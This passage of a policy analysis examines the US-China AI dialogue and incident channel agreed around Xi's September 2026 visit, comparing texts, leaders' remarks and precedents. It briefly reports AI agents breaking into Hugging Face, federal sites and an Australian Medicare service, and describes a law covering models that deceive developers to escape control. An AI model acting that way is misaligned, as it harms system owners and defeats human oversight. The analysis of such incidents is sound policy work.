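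The New York talks count as the first meeting of a new series because different officials led them, in a different channel and with a different agenda, and nobody presented them as a continuation of Geneva. Geneva had not led to a second meeting, so whether the November meeting took place would matter in judging the new dialogue. By 21 September, Bessent had already named the city and approximate month for that meeting. He had also announced the dialogue and the incident line, so the main elements of the summit's AI agreement were public before Xi reached Washington. China had not yet publicly endorsed the incident line.

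## What the Chinese and American texts of September say about AI

China publicly endorsed the incident channel on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs included it in a one-page list of eight results. The Associated Press called the list "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News. The White House had published its own fact sheet at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on 25 September.

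### The eight Chinese outcomes

In shortened form, the Chinese list runs as follows:

1. The two countries will build their relationship of "strategic stability" on respect, fairness and reciprocity.
2. They support each other as hosts of the APEC and G20 summits, and each president intends to attend the other's.
3. Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and nobody may charge tolls on international waterways.
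4. The presidents recall that their countries were allies in the Second World War.
5. They endorse the results of the trade talks, including the Board of Trade, a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangements.
6. Drug and law enforcement agencies have solved several cases together and arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries.
7. The two sides will establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a channel for AI incidents.
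8. The United States welcomes two giant pandas, which China is leasing to Zoo Atlanta.

AI is the seventh item, between drug enforcement and pandas. The order is a poor guide to importance, since the wartime alliance comes before trade, but the AI item is one of the more concrete. In it, the governments promise two new arrangements and set a month for the next meeting. Several other items only state a shared position or recall the past, and the sixth reports work already done.

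China also gave AI its own item, the seventh, instead of placing it under trade. The item does not mention the trade consultation mechanism, although Global Times reported that the commerce ministry had placed the New York talks under that mechanism. The wording would therefore allow the two governments to move AI out of the trade channel later.

In the trade item, the presidents instruct officials to carry out the results. The AI item contains no such instruction, but this probably matters little, because the list's introduction credits the two presidents with all eight results.

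The Associated Press reported that the leaders had extended the trade truce by two months, past both the Shenzhen meeting and the G20 summit in Miami. Negotiators would therefore not have to discuss AI in November just as the truce ran out.

### The military memorandum

Below the eight items, China added that the two armed forces planned to soon sign a memorandum of understanding on how to prevent crises and communicate during them. Such a memorandum is a written arrangement that usually has no legal force. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes it as "in addition to the eight outcomes". The same part of the list covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemembers in China.

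The Chinese text does not mention AI in connection with the memorandum, or the armed forces in the AI item. It therefore does not support the idea that the AI channel is a military hotline, or that the memorandum sets rules for military AI. Readers could easily get either impression from news reports, which tended to run the two subjects together. Both the Associated Press and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) announced the AI channel and the military work in their opening sentences.

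The two channels could still overlap in practice. If AI agents broke into a military network, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both, and the September texts give no guidance on this. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the military dialogue, working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

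### The two AI passages compared

The American wording in the table comes from the fact sheet, as quoted in a Yonhap article in The Korea Times, except for the claim about terminology, which Yonhap and other outlets paraphrased.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list, item 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
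| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| Terminology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | "AI", with no mention of a new term |

The passages are otherwise almost identical. Each has three sentences, which cover the dialogue, the next exchange and the channel, in that order. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the trade site ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages one after the other.

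Other parts of the two documents match less well. According to Yonhap, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. China wrote that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one. On tariffs, the White House announced a consensus on "recommendations", while China announced an "arrangement".

Officials therefore probably agreed on the AI wording. Chinese translators may instead have borrowed the American sentences, since Xinhua published the full list in English about ten hours after the fact sheet appeared. Xinhua's first English notice, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), came out more than four hours before the full list and announced a next "round" of the dialogue, while the full list uses the White House's word, "exchange". In either case, China was willing to publish the American sentences with only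 a few words changed.

Some of those changes mean little. Each government names its own country first by diplomatic custom. The White House's "established" makes the dialogue sound further along than China's "agree on the establishment", but both texts refer to a "next" exchange. Both governments used the more cautious wording for the incident channel, saying only that they agreed to establish one.

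The difference in dates is more interesting, because China's version requires a meeting in November, while the American "by November" would also allow an earlier one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives the American date as "by November", so "by" was not a mistake in Yonhap's quotation.

American officials had given two timetables that week. Bessent had announced a meeting in Shenzhen in about two months, which would be late November. Greer told Al Jazeera on 25 September that another meeting on AI was planned within a month (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026), though he may have meant a preparatory meeting between lower-ranking officials. The White House's "by November" fits both timetables. Yonhap took it to refer to the Shenzhen meeting, which would satisfy both the Chinese and American texts on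 an ordinary reading.

Neither government's AI passage uses the word "safety", although ABC News and CBS News both wrote of an "AI safety channel" in their headlines. In 2023 the White House said the talks agreed with Biden were meant to "improve AI safety". The new phrase, "risks and benefits", is broader and suits China, whose Foreign Ministry had put development alongside governance in May. Chinese negotiators could use the word "benefits" to bring up access to American technology, which would be hard to do in talks about safety.

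### Did China agree to say "super intelligence"?

According to Berkowitz, CBS News and Yonhap, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". This would be a curious concession for China, because the term had become official American usage only days earlier. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that same week that all US government documents would adopt it. He argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", Yonhap reported. At a briefing on the summit's results on 25 September, American officials consistently said "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews.

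Trump's own account of Xi's view was weaker than the White House's. In a social media post on 25 September, quoted by Al Jazeera, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name and that everyone the night before had agreed. This was Trump's impression from an evening that included a state dinner, and it does not show that China had accepted the term for official use.

China's documents all use the old term, artificial intelligence. The Foreign Ministry's list uses "AI" throughout its seventh item, and Xinhua's reports on the results use "artificial intelligence". A reporter then asked the ministry about the American wording, and 新京报 published the exchange at 18:23 Beijing time on 26 September, about an hour after Xinhua's first English notice. In the Chinese original, the reporter uses 超级智能 ("super intelligence") to describe the American text, while the spokesperson uses only 人工智能, the normal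 Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

The spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the US choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus". These remarks left the US to use its own term and imply that the two presidents had not already agreed on one.

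No known Chinese document from the summit adopts the American term. Most likely, Xi did not object to it in Washington, the White House reported this as agreement, and China then avoided contradicting Trump in public just after a friendly visit. China had little reason to dispute a term that the Americans could use whether or not it agreed.

The difference has little practical effect for now, because American officials use the two terms for the same thing. Greer spoke on 25 September of "the race for superintelligence, or AI". The difference could matter more once the governments write rules for the incident channel. A later American administration might read "SI incidents" in the usual, narrower sense of superintelligence, which would exclude many of the accidents the channel could help with, including break-ins by ordinary AI agents. A shared definition would solve the problem, whichever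 term each government preferred.

### What neither passage contains

The September texts contain no such definition. They leave out several other things that a reader might expect from an agreement between the two leading AI powers:

- Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.
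- Neither names the people in charge. Bessent and He Lifeng do not appear, and nor does any ministry or agency.
- Neither provides a budget or staff, or any schedule after the next exchange.
- Neither limits what companies or governments may develop. Trump and Xi had both rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down, Al Jazeera reported.
- Neither includes any means of verification, such as inspections or an exchange of technical data.
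- Neither mentions chips. Greer told reporters on 25 September that sales of the most advanced American chips were "not really happening in these negotiations" and called the chips "the crown jewels of American technology".

The missing definition is the most serious of these omissions, because a warning line is of little use if the two sides disagree about when to call. Officials can still exchange views without inspectors and with very little money. By not naming anyone, the texts also let each government change its team, which could help if China later wanted to send a technology official such as Ding Xuexiang.

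The governments also left out most of what they had raised in Geneva and New York, including runaway agents, non-state actors and American restrictions on technology. The passages do not mention human control either, although Xi spoke of it at the White House. The negotiators seem to have kept what neither side had a reason to refuse.

That leaves two promises that outsiders can check: a further meeting, by or in November, and the creation of the channel, for which neither government set a deadline. Even so, the wording is firmer than China's August 2024 promise of a second Geneva round, which had no date, because a government that let November pass without a meeting would visibly break its word.

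### Greer's "no specific new AI developments"

One American official, Greer, reportedly gave a much more modest account of the summit, saying at the end of the visit that there had been "no specific new AI developments". The quotation comes from *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on the website Auton AI News. The article does not identify the interview or briefing in which Greer said this. Al Jazeera's report of Greer's remarks that day does not include the phrase, and no first-hand report of it is known, so the quotation needs some caution.

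If Greer did make the remark, it is compatible with the fact sheet. Mills reports that Greer also confirmed that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. Bessent had already announced both the dialogue and the incident line on 21 September, so Greer could reasonably have meant that the presidents had added nothing of substance to what the negotiators had settled in New York.

The timing may also explain part of the difference. Mills wrote that the two sides had agreed to "discuss" a mechanism for reporting incidents, but the fact sheet announced an agreement to establish one. Although the article appeared a few hours after the fact sheet, Mills seems to have relied on what officials had said before its release.

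Al Jazeera likewise reported no major breakthrough on AI safety. The main change between 21 and 26 September was that China put its agreement to the incident channel in writing.

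## How Xi and Trump spoke about AI

The agreed passages leave out chips, human control and the rivalry between the two countries. The presidents' own remarks in September cover more topics and show how differently Xi and Trump thought about what governments should do with AI.

Xi made his fullest statement on AI during the talks on the morning of 24 September. It takes up six sentences in the Chinese readout, between the passages on trade and Taiwan (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). In a shorter public remark at the White House that day, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

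### Xi's claims and their origins

Much of Xi's language was already in Chinese policy. In October 2023 he had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles that China proposed to all countries. Other phrases came from Chinese officials' remarks in May 2026.

| Xi's claim on 24 September | Nearest earlier Chinese statement |
|---|---|
| Both countries have strong AI capabilities | Guo Jiakun, May 2026: China and the US are the two leading AI powers |
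| They may compete, but they may cooperate even more | Wang Yi, May 2026: cooperation comes first and competition stays within proper limits |
| They should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" | 2023 Initiative: opposition to exclusive groups and to barriers in the AI supply chain |
| They can discuss risks and benefits and jointly prevent misuse | 2023 Initiative: countries should work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals |
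| AI must stay under human control, put people first and serve good ends | 2023 Initiative: the same three principles |

Accepting the first two claims would mean treating China as a peer and the AI race as only one part of the relationship. The United States would give up little by agreeing, but doing so would clash with the way Trump talks. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that America had a large lead over China, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026).

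Acting on the third claim would require much more of Washington. American export controls are a way of guarding against China, so Washington would have to loosen them if it took Xi's sentence literally. Xi did not mention chips in the passage, but he hardly needed to, because China had long complained that the controls held back its companies, and its officials had pressed that complaint in Geneva.

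The 2023 Initiative was blunter on this subject and objected to "unilateral coercive measures". Xi probably softened the complaint to suit a state visit, while leaving his negotiators free to raise it again. The next day, Greer called advanced chips "crown jewels", which suggests the request had little chance of success.

Xi's principle would also apply to Beijing. In July China was considering its own controls on foreign access to its most powerful models, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to guard against each other.

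The fourth claim, on misuse, comes closest to what the Americans wanted. The 2023 Initiative names criminals and terrorists, who are non-state actors, the group Bessent had been worrying about since May. But in Geneva the American delegation had complained about misuse of AI by China itself. If Xi meant "misuse" as the 2023 text does, his offer to cooperate covered third parties but not what either government might do with AI.

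This part of the readout also helps explain why the two governments published such similar texts. Xi proposed that they "exchange views" on AI's "risks and benefits", and the White House fact sheet contains the same words. The ministry's English readout is time-stamped 07:50 Beijing time on 25 September, more than 27 hours before the fact sheet appeared. Chinese translators could not have copied the phrase from the fact sheet, so negotiators had probably agreed on it by the time the presidents met.

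In his last claim, on human control, Xi asked almost nothing specific of Washington. The 2023 Initiative treats human control mainly as a task for developers, who should make their systems easier to explain and predict. Xi was more general and did not say who should have control or which decisions people must keep for themselves. The Lima statement was much narrower, but it specified one such decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

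Xi's public remark is weak evidence of any change in Beijing, because it repeated a position China had held for almost three years. The Business Times took it as a sign of "some openness to setting boundaries", and it did contrast with what Trump said. Xi's request that the two countries stop guarding against each other was newer, and he presented it to Trump as friendly advice.

### Wang Yi's briefing and the question about the UN

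Wang Yi presented Xi's proposal as something both presidents had accepted when he briefed the Chinese press after Xi's return. He said they had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither government's agreed passage on AI mentions misuse. Trump may well have gone along with the idea, since his Treasury Secretary had promoted a version of it, but the only evidence that he agreed comes from the Chinese side.

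While discussing trade, Wang also asked the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly. That request would naturally extend to AI companies, including the six that American agencies had accused on 8 September of distillation.

China had argued for years that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, whether that position had shifted and whether the dialogue could be a sufficient framework for the whole world. The reporter suggested that a dialogue between two countries was closer to the American model.

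Guo replied that China still wanted a "fair and equitable" global system with the UN as the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said China would pursue the dialogue with Washington at the same time, both to advance AI for good and as part of "strategic stability". In Xinhua's translation, carried by Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he offered exchanges through the dialogue "and other channels". Guo did not directly say whether talks between two countries were enough, though calling the UN the main channel implies that they were not.

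His answer is consistent with China's earlier conduct. Chinese officials argued for the UN's role at a bilateral meeting with the Americans in Geneva in 2024. A government can support both bilateral talks and the UN's role, much as nuclear powers have negotiated with each other and also taken part in UN bodies.

The United States had just refused the UN route. In his speech of 22 September, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). UN rules that Washington ignored would do little to restrain American companies, so China has a better chance of influencing those companies and their government through the bilateral talks.

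China had not backed every multilateral proposal either. Before the UN meetings, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States signed, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

### Wang's call for global rules

Wang went further on 23 October in Xiongan, a new city that China is building south of Beijing. He was meeting two Americans, John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. He repeated Xi's phrase about capability and responsibility almost word for word, then called for work on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

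Rules and standards are more ambitious than the exchange of views and the incident channel that the September texts provide for. They also bring back the question Guo had faced, since other governments could reasonably ask what was left for the UN to do if China and the United States wrote rules for everyone. The two countries could reconcile the two positions by agreeing on a draft and taking it to the UN, but Wang's reported remarks do not discuss this or suggest that he had a particular text in mind.

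Wang's remarks also warrant some caution because he was speaking to sympathetic visitors during a forum on global governance, where a call for global rules was to be expected. The forum promoted Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025, which covers international institutions in general and is separate from the 2023 AI initiative.

### Why Trump preferred "super intelligence"

Days before his UN speech, Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new name for AI from "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). He wrote that many people found the existing words "inaccurate, and very ineloquent". The name he announced at the UN was not one of the three.

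His explanations were mostly about how the words sound. He objected that "artificial" suggests something fake, and told the General Assembly that the new term "sounds much better" and was "much more accurate". On 29 September he told reporters he was making the change "because it's not artificial". He was renaming the same technology, and did not argue in any of these remarks that it had reached superintelligence in the usual sense.

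Some observers thought the name signaled a policy. Stan cited the technology writer Lance Ulanoff, who argued that Trump's real message was that he did not want AI regulated at home or abroad. The rest of the speech supports this reading, though right after calling the technology "amazing", Trump added, "but we have to be careful."

The exact wording of some of these quotations is uncertain because Stan could not find an official transcript on the day of the speech and news outlets' versions differed in places. The General Assembly showed little enthusiasm for the new term. Borenstein wrote that world leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence".

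### Trump's dismissal of the dangers

Trump set out his views on AI risk most fully between 12 and 14 September, in response to the heads of American AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that development needed pacing.

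On Sunday, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In two much harsher posts on Monday, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Monday was the third day in a row that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

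He repeated the argument at the UN in calmer language. "Every major new technology brings challenges," he said, and super intelligence was "no exception". But he claimed that the people predicting disaster from AI had once said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

This is a poor argument, even apart from the climate science. The 2018 UN report he was referring to warned that the world could pass a temperature threshold in about 12 years. As Borenstein pointed out, it did not predict that everyone would die. And the best-known warnings about AI that month came from Amodei and Altman, who were not climate campaigners and whose companies stood to lose money from a slowdown.

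Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, tried to explain why companies would ask for regulation. Trump called such requests bad business, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance suspected a hidden motive and said the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). The two explanations do not fit together well, because rules that would bankrupt the companies could hardly be a trick for their benefit. Vance's is more plausible, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but the dangers could still be real even if that were the motive.

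At the UN, António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, warned of "killer robots" and called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Guterres had made AI sound like a science-fiction film, while Trump had treated it as a non-issue. Hoffmann thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms keep powerful autonomous systems under control, and Xi did not identify any in his remarks either.

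### Why Trump would not add guardrails

Trump's main reason for refusing new limits on AI was the American lead. He wrote on 14 September that people worried about AI only because the United States was ahead of every other country "by a lot", and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. At the UN he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

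Boak wrote that spending on AI had accounted for a large share of American economic growth in Trump's second term, and shares slipped on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. But many voters opposed new data centres and feared for their jobs, and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

If the winner of the race gains everything, a country that slows down alone takes a serious risk. But Trump's reasoning does not rule out limits that both countries observe, since those could leave the American lead intact. Altman had made a similar point when he wrote that companies would need the government's help "for international coordination". Trump's worry about China is therefore also a reason to talk to China, provided that each side can check whether the other is keeping its promises, which the September texts give them no way to do.

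### What Trump thought existing powers could do

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As evidence, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

The ban shows that the government could act against a model without a new AI law. But it targeted one company, with which the administration was already quarrelling, and other developers can learn little from it about what they may do. A safeguard that depends on one president's judgement can also disappear when that president leaves office, as happened in 2025 when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight. Trump issued his own fuller order more than 16 months later, in June 2026.

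Trump relied on AI companies for everyday safety. On 29 September he invited 31 guests to lunch at the White House, including Amodei, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and stressed self-regulation over government rules. The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) describes calls in Congress at the time for stronger oversight.

News about OpenAI that week could support either side. The company had just disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three American federal agencies, which suggests self-regulation was failing. The day before the lunch, it also announced it was cancelling the release of its latest model, so at least one developer was willing to hold back a product.

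Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was Trump's most useful ally in the industry. He had described the risks of AI as overblown, and when Trump phoned him during a podcast interview on 14 September, they agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the build-out slowed, so Huang's opinion warrants the same caution that Vance applied to the companies asking for rules.

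### Where the two presidents agreed and disagreed

Before the summit talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

He was right about the pace of development. China's Foreign Ministry had also rejected the American companies' calls to slow down, and Xi did not ask for a pause or a limit on the size of models. Both presidents expected AI to bring great benefits and were willing to have their officials discuss its risks.

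China wanted change on most other points. Leaving AI exactly where it was would keep the export controls in place, and American politicians were more inclined to tighten them. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the chip curbs to Chinese customers who use the chips remotely through cloud services. Experts quoted in Global Times criticised the bill as "zero-sum". Xi's advice that the two countries not guard against each other and Trump's determination to stay ahead cannot both guide American policy on chips.

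The two sides also disagreed about international rules. Wang wanted standards that apply everywhere and a central role for the UN, while Trump rejected global control of AI outright. A bilateral dialogue avoids this dispute as long as officials only exchange views. The dispute would return if they tried to write common rules, because China would probably want to take those rules to the UN.

Human control was the easiest of Xi's claims for Trump to accept. Trump's own guardrail was a person, the president, so he could endorse the phrase without adding rules for American companies. Xi could also endorse it without adding rules in China, because he had not defined it.

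## The communication channel for AI incidents

The two governments defined the incident channel almost as vaguely as they defined human control. In September, each promised the channel in a single sentence. By 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, neither had publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

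Most of the other details come from Bessent, who proposed the channel to He Lifeng. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries were still only planning a line for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

According to EconoTimes's summary of Bessent's remarks, either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Read literally, this does not cover a call from a government that has found strange software in its networks and wants to ask whose it is, although that call could be just as useful.

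*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to make themselves easier to understand, so that an accident is less likely to start a conflict. The channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism made for AI crises, and that the two sides would only have to admit shared weaknesses, without needing to trust each other first.

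Both governments have a reason to want the channel. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the Indian news site ThePrint that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

### The "red telephone" and closer precedents

Berkowitz noted that some observers have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The original was a teleprinter link for written messages, not a telephone, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up between Washington and Moscow. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) recalled how slow diplomacy had been during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph courier, and the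 ambassador could only hope that the courier would not stop to chat on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is a poor model for AI incidents because it was built to help leaders exchange messages quickly. Those leaders commanded their countries' military forces and could decide for themselves when to write. In an AI incident, the first person to know is more likely to be an engineer at a company, and a president may be one of the last. Governments can already send messages across the Pacific in seconds, but they need a way to learn that an incident has happened.

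The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are closer to what officials would have to build. Washington and Moscow agreed to set them up in 1987, and their staff exchange notifications under arms control agreements around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the short, fixed format of these messages is useful because agreeing on it makes governments think through technical and organisational questions in advance. The rules can also be precise. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of a test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, so a duty officer who receives the launch plan does not have to judge whether to notify the other side.

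Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also explains where the model fails. The centres pass on what governments know about their own weapons, but private companies build frontier AI. She concludes that such a centre is pointless unless the state regulates those companies. That goes a little too far, since Washington could use even a poorly informed office to answer a question from Beijing. But the office could not promise early warning if it depended on what companies chose to tell it.

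The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires governments to report accidents at facilities run by companies as well as by states. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Soviet authorities had made no public announcement of the explosion until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. The convention applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that could matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must then notify the affected countries "forthwith" of the accident's nature, time and exact location. China and the United States have both been parties since the 1980s, so each has already accepted a duty to report such accidents by its own companies.

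The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents has the advantage that a government that hides a radiation leak can expect its neighbours to detect it. An AI channel would lack this advantage, because investigators may need weeks to trace an intrusion by AI agents to the company that ran them, if they can trace it at all. The convention also doesn't require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would probably make a similar exception for military systems.

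China and the United States have their own discouraging history with direct lines. They agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998. Lim and Kok recall that a year later, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, the American embassy's calls went unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries had had a telephone link for 15 years by February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

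The equipment did not cause the problem in 2023. Chinese officials probably have little freedom to talk before their leaders have settled on a position, and they may also refuse to talk when they are angry because they see a conversation as a favour. Written notices would reduce both problems, because a duty officer can acknowledge a notice without discussing it or speaking for the leadership. The fixed-format notices used by the risk reduction centres therefore look more promising for AI incidents than a telephone.

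### Which incidents would count

The two governments have agreed only that the channel is for "AI incidents" or, in the American text, "SI incidents". Three descriptions of the threshold have circulated, and they would cover different sets of incidents. Bessent spoke of national security events in September, as Stanciuc reported, and of serious incidents in November. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested fast-moving incidents that cross or might cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

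In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. The incident would meet Sheehan's test because it crossed a border, but it might not meet a national security test, and whether it was "serious" is debatable. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. Had the service been Chinese, Beijing might have gone all summer without knowing who had entered its systems.

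In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A definition modelled on the 1986 convention would avoid the argument over what threatens national security. It could cover any AI system that acts without authorisation and has entered, or is likely to enter, the other country's networks in a way that could do harm there.

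Such a definition would still leave out deliberate operations, since neither government will report its own hacking. The receiving side would often see the same traces whether an incident was deliberate or not. For this reason, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, put shared definitions first among the four tasks of the standing body they propose. Kyle Chan of Brookings instead suggested "selective sharing", in which the two sides would discuss limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose.

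### How each government would hear of an incident

The September texts place no duty on companies, and a government can only pass on what it knows. Domestic rules in each country fill part of this gap. The most relevant in the United States is a California state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The most relevant in China are national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in 2025. The table gives the deadlines that applied when the rules took effect; later amendments may have changed them.

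| | California's SB 53 | China's incident reporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 November 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Operators of networks in China |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The provincial internet regulator, for most operators |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
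| Faster rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Officials must pass the gravest cases to the national regulator within a further hour, or half an hour for critical infrastructure |

On paper, the Chinese government would learn of a grave incident at an ordinary company within five hours, and of one at a power grid or telephone network within an hour and a half. The US government might not learn of such an incident at all, because SB 53 reports go to a state office, which may forward them to the federal government but does not have to. The federal government only encourages companies to give it access to their models, Al-Sayed writes, and some recent hacking incidents became public only because companies reported themselves. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it is not due to apply until January 2027.

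SB 53 also requires reports of only some AI incidents. It requires a report if loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that costs a foreign company a few million dollars and hurts nobody could fall outside all of these categories.

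The Chinese measures require fast reporting, but they apply to operators whose own networks suffer an incident. A Chinese AI company whose agents broke into an American network might not have to report it, because its own systems could be working normally. California's rules, by contrast, apply to the developer, on whom a warning to the other country would mainly depend.

Open-weight models make this harder still. Once someone downloads such a model and runs it elsewhere, its developer may never hear of an incident, and neither government would have a company to ask. If Bessent's phrase about each country's own models includes open-weight ones, China would have promised warnings that it often could not give.

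### Who would send a warning, and what it would say

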